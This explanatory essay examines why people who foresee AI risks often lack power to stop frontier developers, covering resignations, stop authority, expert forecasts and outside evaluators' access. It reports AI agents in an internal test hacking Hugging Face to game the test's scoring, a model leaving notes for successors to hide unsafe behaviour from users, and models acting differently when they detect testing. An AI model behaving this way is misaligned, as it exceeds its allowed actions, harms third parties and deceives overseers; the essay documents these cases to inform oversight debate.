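# Why people who foresee AI risks often lack the positions to prevent harm: access, incentives and the governance gap

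## The argument and the people it is about

Many people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm have no power to prevent it. Some work outside the companies that build the technology and know little about what happens inside them. Others work inside and know a good deal, but cannot decide what the company does. A few run the companies and share the worry, but say they cannot stop alone while competitors carry on. The governance gap is the separation between those who understand a risk and those with the power and duty to act on it. Debate about the gap centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about at what point warnings fail to lead to action, and about whether the people who give them should have more say.

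### Two researchers in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a developer feeds a model large amounts of text, images and code, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and it would be self-improving if it did the research that produced its successors. Coxon added that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak carefully to the press admit in private that they are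 afraid.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have begun to vest, or become his own. The prospect of losing such shares keeps some other employees quiet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reported that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he is right. His warning was a forecast. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that in the period ahead a company under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had first taken his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but then decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in the race.

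Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. According to Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026), Hubinger founded a team in 2024 to try to prove that the company's own safety techniques fail. He did not resign, but he wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low; he worries about what will happen once AI systems improve AI systems.

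Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Coxon's departure and the reply to it as two responses to the same trap, in which everybody believes in the danger and nobody believes that stopping alone would help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called within days for a slower pace across the industry, and also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes from this that the dispute was never about the facts. That conclusion is too quick, because the two sides disagree about what rivals would do, which nobody can check in advance. The case for staying rests on the prediction that a less careful developer would take the lead if Anthropic gave it up. Coxon doubts this, and told Mills that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps people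 justify pushing ahead.

Coxon could withdraw his labour, and Hubinger could test a safety technique and report that it fails, but published accounts of their jobs mention no right to halt a training run, deny colleagues access to a model or postpone a release. Coxon hoped for agreements among American developers on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which were even further beyond either man's power. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never says what people are supposed to do about the danger. Coxon did name those two measures, but he did not say who would bring them about, and no single employee or company could.

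### From training to release

How a developer makes a model determines what a person could have stopped. Executives first commit chips, staff and money to a training run, which begins with pretraining. The developer then trains the model further, largely by reinforcement learning (the "RL run" of Coxon's thread), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Staff test successive versions for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for behaviour nobody asked for. Employees often use the model inside the company well before the public hears of it, to write code and run experiments that go into the next model. The developer releases the model last, often to chosen customers before everyone else. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

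| Point of the halt | What the halt prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer never builds the model | Rivals' models |
| During training | Further gains in ability | A partly trained model that staff can still run |
| Before internal use | The model's work on company systems and on its successor | A finished model that someone could steal |
| Before release | Misuse by customers and the public | Everything the model does inside the company |
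| After release | Further use through the developer's own servers | Harm already done, and any published weights |

The public sees a model when it is released, but that can be a late point to intervene. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that in the summer of 2026, models under internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over release would not have prevented that attack. It also would not address Hubinger's greatest fear, because AI that speeds up AI research does so during internal use.

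Written limits on that stage can be weak. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, charges that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use, and that the other no longer commits the company to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sets out these charges and Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices the company has made, including delaying a model called Mythos. The delay was a real halt, but Anthropic's leaders were free to grant or refuse it.

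Stop authority is the recognised right to halt the training, internal use or release of a model, not just to advise against it. A person with stop authority need not persuade anyone first. An engineer may have the password that shuts down a training run and still lack this authority, because colleagues would restart the run and the company would probably dismiss her. After the summer's incidents, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs to pause some training and testing while they investigated. They could also end the pauses. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable it had released.

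### Three versions of the argument

The claim that people who foresee AI risks lack the position to prevent harm combines three separate complaints, and addressing one may not help with the others.

One complaint is that outsiders lack information. Academics, journalists, legislators and most regulators see only what developers choose to publish and what they can learn by experimenting on released models. Coxon told Mills that models that detect they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of working with them, but outsiders depend on insiders to report that this happens and how often. If lack of information is the main problem, the remedy is to give outsiders more access. Legislators can require disclosure, or developers can admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to its systems, documents or staff.

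Another version of the argument is that insiders lack authority. Samuel Marks, who leads a different safety group at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him at length. These people already have the information, but they need either the authority to stop work themselves or a safe way to reach someone who has it. This version therefore leads to proposals for safety teams with a veto, legal protection for whistleblowers, and boards whose members do not profit from faster development.

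The remaining complaint is about the leaders, who have authority but say they are not free to use it. Marks attributed their conduct to commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible developers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers (Nolan puts the number above 1,300) asked the United States government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. People of that rank do not need a whistleblower line. They were asking for a constraint that would also bind their competitors, which only a law or an agreement among developers can provide.

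All three complaints can be true at once, but they call for different policies. If the leaders keep going because they fear rivals, a safety team with a veto would face the same pressure as soon as it used the veto. Publishing more about the models would help the public understand the race but would not enable them to slow it.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which conflicts with the picture of staff who see the danger and bosses who ignore it. If he is right, shifting power from executives to safety staff would move it between people who already agree about the danger. But his remark is one employee's impression, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes sceptics' explanation for executives' gloom, which is that talk of extinction makes the product sound all-powerful. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that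 many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them and felt they had to win. If so, giving safety staff more power could matter a good deal at one company and hardly at all at the other.

### Five steps from foresight to prevention

A warning can prevent harm only if someone sees the evidence, speaks about it and is believed, and if someone with the authority to stop the work can do so and bear the consequences. Different people are involved at each step.

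An AI developer's safety team and the other technical employees around it see the most. The safety team's job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the developer's models. Executives see what staff bring to them, and directors mostly see what executives bring. Academics, regulators and legislators are further removed. Freedom to speak runs in nearly the opposite order, since an employee may lose their job for being candid, while a professor can speak freely but has less to tell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about risk.

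Whether people believe a warning depends on more than the evidence. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a message much like Coxon's and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and drew about one million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development. Lichtenberg, who compares the cases, attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by September. He also points out that attention can build around a false claim as easily as around a true one.

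People can also come to believe in the risk without much changing as a result. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI. At the same hearing, OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, said she did not know the probability of catastrophe, but that 1, 10 or 20 per cent would all be unacceptable. Dugan reports both statements in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, and adds that the council is considering a bill for a city-run "kill switch". That would be a form of stop authority, though the city would have trouble enforcing it against a training run in another state.

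At present, the authority to halt a model rests mainly with chief executives and the directors who can usually replace them. Regulators have only the authority that legislators have given them. Investors cannot halt a particular model, but they can withhold money or press the directors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive who halts development gives up revenue and perhaps the lead, and gains little safety if competitors continue. Legislators face a similar problem, since many fear that a pause at home would favour China.

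How much a remedy helps depends on which step is weakest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the ones before it did, and the last, a bearable sacrifice, succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Then about 4 per cent of warnings lead to prevention (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). Perfect information, free speech, full belief and secure authority would together raise that to 10 per cent, while raising only the last step to 80 per cent would raise it to about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured the real values, and someone who thinks speech or authority is the weakest step would rank the remedies differently using the same calculation.

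Researchers can also prevent harm by finding a working fix, which does not require the power to halt a model. Marks says he does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. The five steps describe what has to happen when a fix is not ready in time, which is the current situation for superintelligence as Hubinger describes it.

Some people who warn about AI risks do hold positions of influence. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had joined OpenAI's board by November 2026. In an interview that month, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows the current course, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He argued that developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they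 can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, and to get such a pause as a director he would have to persuade the rest of the board.

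## Whether the warnings are reliable, and why decision-makers discount them

The argument about the governance gap assumes that the people who warn about AI foresee real risks. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, so the evidence that the warnings are reliable is indirect. It consists mainly of how common the worry is among informed people and how well those people have predicted smaller things.

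### What AI researchers expect

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

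These averages hide wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in the 2023 survey, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Whatever the right number is, many of these researchers are far from it. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, so an official who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

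The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098, and the group does not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring (staying close to a number one has already heard) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Selection bias is a particular concern when nine in ten people do not reply, because worried researchers may be more likely to answer. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts maintains that critics underrate its method, partly because it described an earlier survey too briefly. It accepts that its latest sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish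 less at the venues it draws on.

The researchers also disagree on what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Many evidently see a serious risk but do not want a slowdown.

### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts that it can later score from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. In its May and June 2026 survey, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates assuming slow or rapid AI progress, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports the estimates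 that assume neither.

| Median forecast of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures are lower than those from AI Impacts, partly because the question is narrower. AI Impacts set no deadline, and its question included a permanent loss of human power, which could happen without a tenth of humanity dying. The panel does expect smaller-scale harm. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent.

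Another group of experts was much more pessimistic. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continues as usual, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with a 62 per cent chance, over 25 years, of an event that kills at least 50 people.

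Discussion does not seem to settle disagreements about AI risk. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics' at 0.12 per cent.

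The forecasters' low estimates should be treated with care because of their record on AI progress. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. It solved five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump is smaller than it sounds. But the institute had already found that forecasters' predictions were too low on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

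Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, credited an early version of Anthropic's Mythos with 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

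If the experts underestimate the speed of progress, the table's last row, which doubles the risk by 2100, deserves more weight than its second. But their missed forecasts don't show that the most pessimistic insiders are right. A model can pass a programming test years earlier than the experts predicted without making catastrophe more likely than they already assume for a model of that ability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what developers' leaders say about imminent superintelligence, so progress could be faster than the panel expects and still slower than those leaders predict.

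Staff at AI developers tend to give the highest estimates of extinction risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Such people have seen models that the panel has not, but people who fear AI are also more likely to join safety teams. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Insiders' reports of how models behave are therefore better evidence than their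 estimates of extinction risk.

### A warning borne out and a warning judged excessive

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, lists reward hacking as one of the problems. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Outside investigators found that the agents took part mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it, SMARTmania reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the attack as partly what "doomers" had long worried about.

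The 2016 paper described the mechanism correctly, but it gave no date or probability, and an attack on one company is weak evidence about extinction. The case also complicates the claim that people who foresee AI risks lack the positions to prevent harm. By the summer of 2026, Amodei had run Anthropic for years, and its models, too, had taken unsanctioned actions during testing.

Amodei also helped write a warning that many researchers came to regard as overblown. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had published their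 own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of abuse followed, so OpenAI's caution does not explain why so little went wrong. The company had overestimated how much people would misuse a model of that quality.

The delay did little harm, and OpenAI had presented it as an experiment, so it may still have been a reasonable choice. But it gave sceptics an example they have cited ever since. The same man was behind both warnings, so a decision-maker could not have told them apart by who gave them.

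### Why a sensible official may ignore a true warning

Suppose that 100 warnings reach a minister's office in a year and that 5 of them are true. A good adviser flags 80 per cent of the true warnings and only 20 per cent of the false ones, so the minister sees 4 true warnings and 19 false ones. Only about 17 per cent of the flagged warnings are true. A minister who has watched five in six of them come to nothing will start to doubt the true ones too, even though nobody involved is foolish or corrupt.

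The result depends heavily on how common true warnings are. If 20 of the 100 were true, the same adviser would flag 16 true ones and 16 false ones, so half of the warnings flagged to the minister would be true. Officials can estimate the share of true warnings from experience for hacking or fraud, but they have no such experience of human extinction. This is a large part of why the 11 worried people and the 11 sceptics could read the same evidence and still disagree so much.

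A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. The rule is to take a precaution when

*probability that the warning is true × loss the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution.*

Suppose each precaution costs $10 million and avoids a $100 million loss if the warning is true. Acting on all 23 flagged warnings costs $230 million and saves $400 million, so the minister should act on every one, even though 19 of the precautions will prove unnecessary. Acting on all 100 warnings would cost $1 billion and save $500 million, so the adviser's sorting is useful despite being imperfect. If the precautions worked only half the time, acting on the 23 would save $200 million, which is less than it would cost.

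Under the rule, even the low forecasts for AI look serious. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 amounts to roughly 800,000 expected deaths. The rule is difficult to apply because of its second term, the loss that a given precaution would avoid. Executives who say that a pause by one company would achieve nothing may accept the probability but deny that the pause would avoid much loss. A pause also has drawbacks that are hard to quantify, such as delays to medicines.

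But if the imagined loss is large enough, the rule calls for enormous spending in response to any story with a probability above zero, and officials hear many such stories. One alternative is a fixed threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. By that standard, a government that believed the 272 specialists would already have to act on 18 kinds of AI risk.

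### Clarke and Eddy on ignored experts

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines experts who predicted disasters but could not get anyone to act. Clarke ran counterterrorism at the White House and warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. One of the experts in the book is Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist who told a Japanese government panel in 2009 that a huge tsunami had struck the coast near the Fukushima nuclear plant in the year 869. The plant's owner had not raised its defences by the time another huge tsunami struck in 2011.

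Clarke and Eddy call such people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and look in four places for the reasons they are ignored. The warning may describe something that has never happened before, or sound outlandish. The decision-makers may not understand the subject, or may each assume it is someone else's responsibility. The person giving the warning is typically an expert who argues from data, but may be anxious or abrasive. The critics may have built careers on the opposite view, or may be scientists who dislike speaking before they are certain. Warnings about superintelligence fit much of this pattern, and their book has a chapter on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone.

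But Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases because the warnings came true, which left out false alarms like the 19 on the minister's desk. Cranks can also be anxious, abrasive and full of data, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the features in the book distinguish Cassandras from people who are ignored and wrong. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst whom the book features for foreseeing trouble before the financial crisis of 2008, predicted in 2010 that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, but they did not. The book explains well how a sound warning can fail, but it gives a decision-maker little help in recognising one. That would require someone to record warnings when people make them and count the misses as well as the hits, as the forecasting panel has begun to do.

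### Hype, and the slow spread of technology

Some sceptics also discount the warnings as advertising for the developers' products. Jacob Coxon anticipated this in his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", but such denials prove little. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more candid in her Palisade interview, encouraging viewers to be suspicious because a developer pays her.

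Hype may explain how loudly some executives talk about the danger of AI, but it does not explain why researchers outside the companies share the worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many signatories of a 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, are independent of industry. The AI Impacts survey is stronger evidence, because its median was 10 per cent even though it probably underrepresents the frontier developers. Academics may also gain when their field seems important, but this has little connection to anyone's sales. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from selling shares to the public that year, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Delaying a share sale would be an expensive way to advertise, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons and do not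 always give the real one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more substantial case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations change how they use AI slowly, even when models improve quickly in the laboratory. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and they expect that hospitals and power companies will not hand over critical decisions as soon as a model passes a test. This delay would give society time to find and fix problems. They favour building resilience to many kinds of failure over restricting the technology. They have also argued elsewhere that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and the spread from 0.12 to 20 per cent supports that claim.

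The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because it happened during a developer's own test and didn't depend on a hospital or power company adopting AI first. The same would be true of AI that improves AI, which Evan Hubinger fears. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had failed at ordinary computer security, which ordinary measures can fix, and that no catastrophe followed. The disagreement is about whether developers will continue to have failures small enough to learn from. The forecasters also disagreed about this, and some gave catastrophe a low probability because they expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

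### Present harms and the right to decide

Researchers who study the harm that AI already does have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. They too foresaw harm and lacked the power to prevent it. *Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female and found error rates of up to 35 per cent for darker-skinned women, against less than 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. That June, amid nationwide protests over policing, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its own system. Gebru later left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

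This warning rested on a test that anyone could repeat, unlike a forecast of extinction. It still took two years and a protest movement to get the companies to act, so people who warn about superintelligence cannot blame their difficulties only on a lack of proof.

Survey evidence partly supports these researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. However, a person can think extinction is possible without worrying about it most. Some measures, such as letting outsiders test models, would also help with both kinds of harm.

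The democratic objection would hold even if every warning were accurate. Someone who knows that a risk is 5 per cent has no special knowledge of whether 5 per cent is too much, because that depends on what people hope to gain and who would bear the loss. Nobody elected the safety staff of AI companies, and a small group with the power to halt a technology could abuse that power or accept more or less risk than most people would.

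The usual reply is that nobody elected the chief executives either. They already decide how much risk everyone else runs, and extinction would leave no electorate to reverse the choice. Voters may also be more cautious than the researchers. Kommersant reports that in a poll of 2,100 American adults, commissioned by Politico in mid-September 2026, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The poll came days after Coxon's thread, and public opinion on AI is not very stable or consistent. In the same poll, 63 per cent saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, but the public in the institute's survey that spring put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at only 35 per cent.

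The objection is stronger against some of the worried insiders' proposals than others. It is weaker against the July petition to the United States government by developers' employees, because they were asking elected officials to decide. It is stronger against giving a safety team a veto, although the veto would restrain only the company that granted it, and a legislature could set its limits.

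## What outsiders can see, and the evaluators now working inside developers

Most outsiders still know only what developers publish and what they can learn by testing released models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave desks and laptops to six researchers from the non-profit testing group METR, and in November OpenAI agreed to admit people from four organisations. These evaluators' findings depend on how much each company lets them see.

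### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early account of the problem by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets auditors send a model questions and read its answers. They also need white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built it, such as its code, training data and internal test results. The paper suggests that a developer could grant this access without losing its secrets if auditors worked on its premises or through a controlled connection, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors.

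Anyone with an account can study the public product and find many harms to users, such as bad medical advice. The public product is also the only place to learn how a model behaves with millions of real people and all its filters on. But when a model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it could have done what was asked.

A tester with deeper access to the model can train its refusals away, or use a version without filters, and measure what it is able to do. She may also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers often hide or summarise this reasoning. Some models behave well because they suspect they are being tested, and the chain of thought may reveal this when the answer doesn't.

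People with access to internal documents and logs can see what has already gone wrong, and sometimes why. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes one example from OpenAI's own research. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone who tested only the finished product would have had little chance of discovering this, and no way to check whether the training had rewarded it.

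Interviews with staff reveal what nobody wrote down, such as an objection that a manager overruled or a safeguard that engineers routinely bypass. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The remaining level is access to unreleased models while the developer is using them. Only someone inside can check whether a new model is sabotaging the company's research, or speeding it up so much that staff can no longer follow it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that they had removed nothing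 important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

The public sees much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed some of the questions, so the real decline may be smaller. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with the other large American developers in between. Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

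A reader of a developer's safety report therefore often has to trust someone who has seen more of the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR noted that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how staff use the company's models. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

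### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how slowly information can reach outsiders. The attack began in a test that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI held the records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

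OpenAI then invited two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, to investigate. They had two days on site at first and later returned twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack and more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified the culprit.

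More access for outsiders would have shortened only part of this delay. During the first week, nobody at OpenAI had made the connection, and an evaluator working there might have missed it too. During the next five weeks, OpenAI could decide who investigated and for how long. Some of that time was needed, because an early account could have been wrong or helped other attackers. But the public learned of a break-in within days because the victim noticed it and chose to announce it, and a less capable victim might not have done either.

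This may have happened elsewhere. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the lawsuit and says the attack led to a wave of admissions about similar behaviour, including the hacking of an Australian government website.

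The investigation team was too small to read all the evidence. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading them all at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The investigators also worked away from OpenAI's offices, but they still had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

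### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions, taken from the company's post, that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to meet. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test fails, for instance because the model is only pretending to share its makers' aims. They also need financial and operational independence, access that extends to how Anthropic trained the model and protects it, and freedom to publish what they observe.

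Few evaluators get all of this yet. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without permission, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds access like an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier, and CNA reports that Anthropic will consider moving it up after SecureBio's current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face in October.

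OpenAI has long let outsiders test early versions of its models, a practice it dates to GPT-4. It says that outside groups checked GPT-5 for deception and for skills such as hacking before its release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them was that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Computer security researchers commonly give software companies time to do this, though a long delay would also suit a company that wanted bad news to be out of date by the time it was published.

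OpenAI announced the new agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that tries to explain models by analysing their inner workings, will help monitor training and correct problems.

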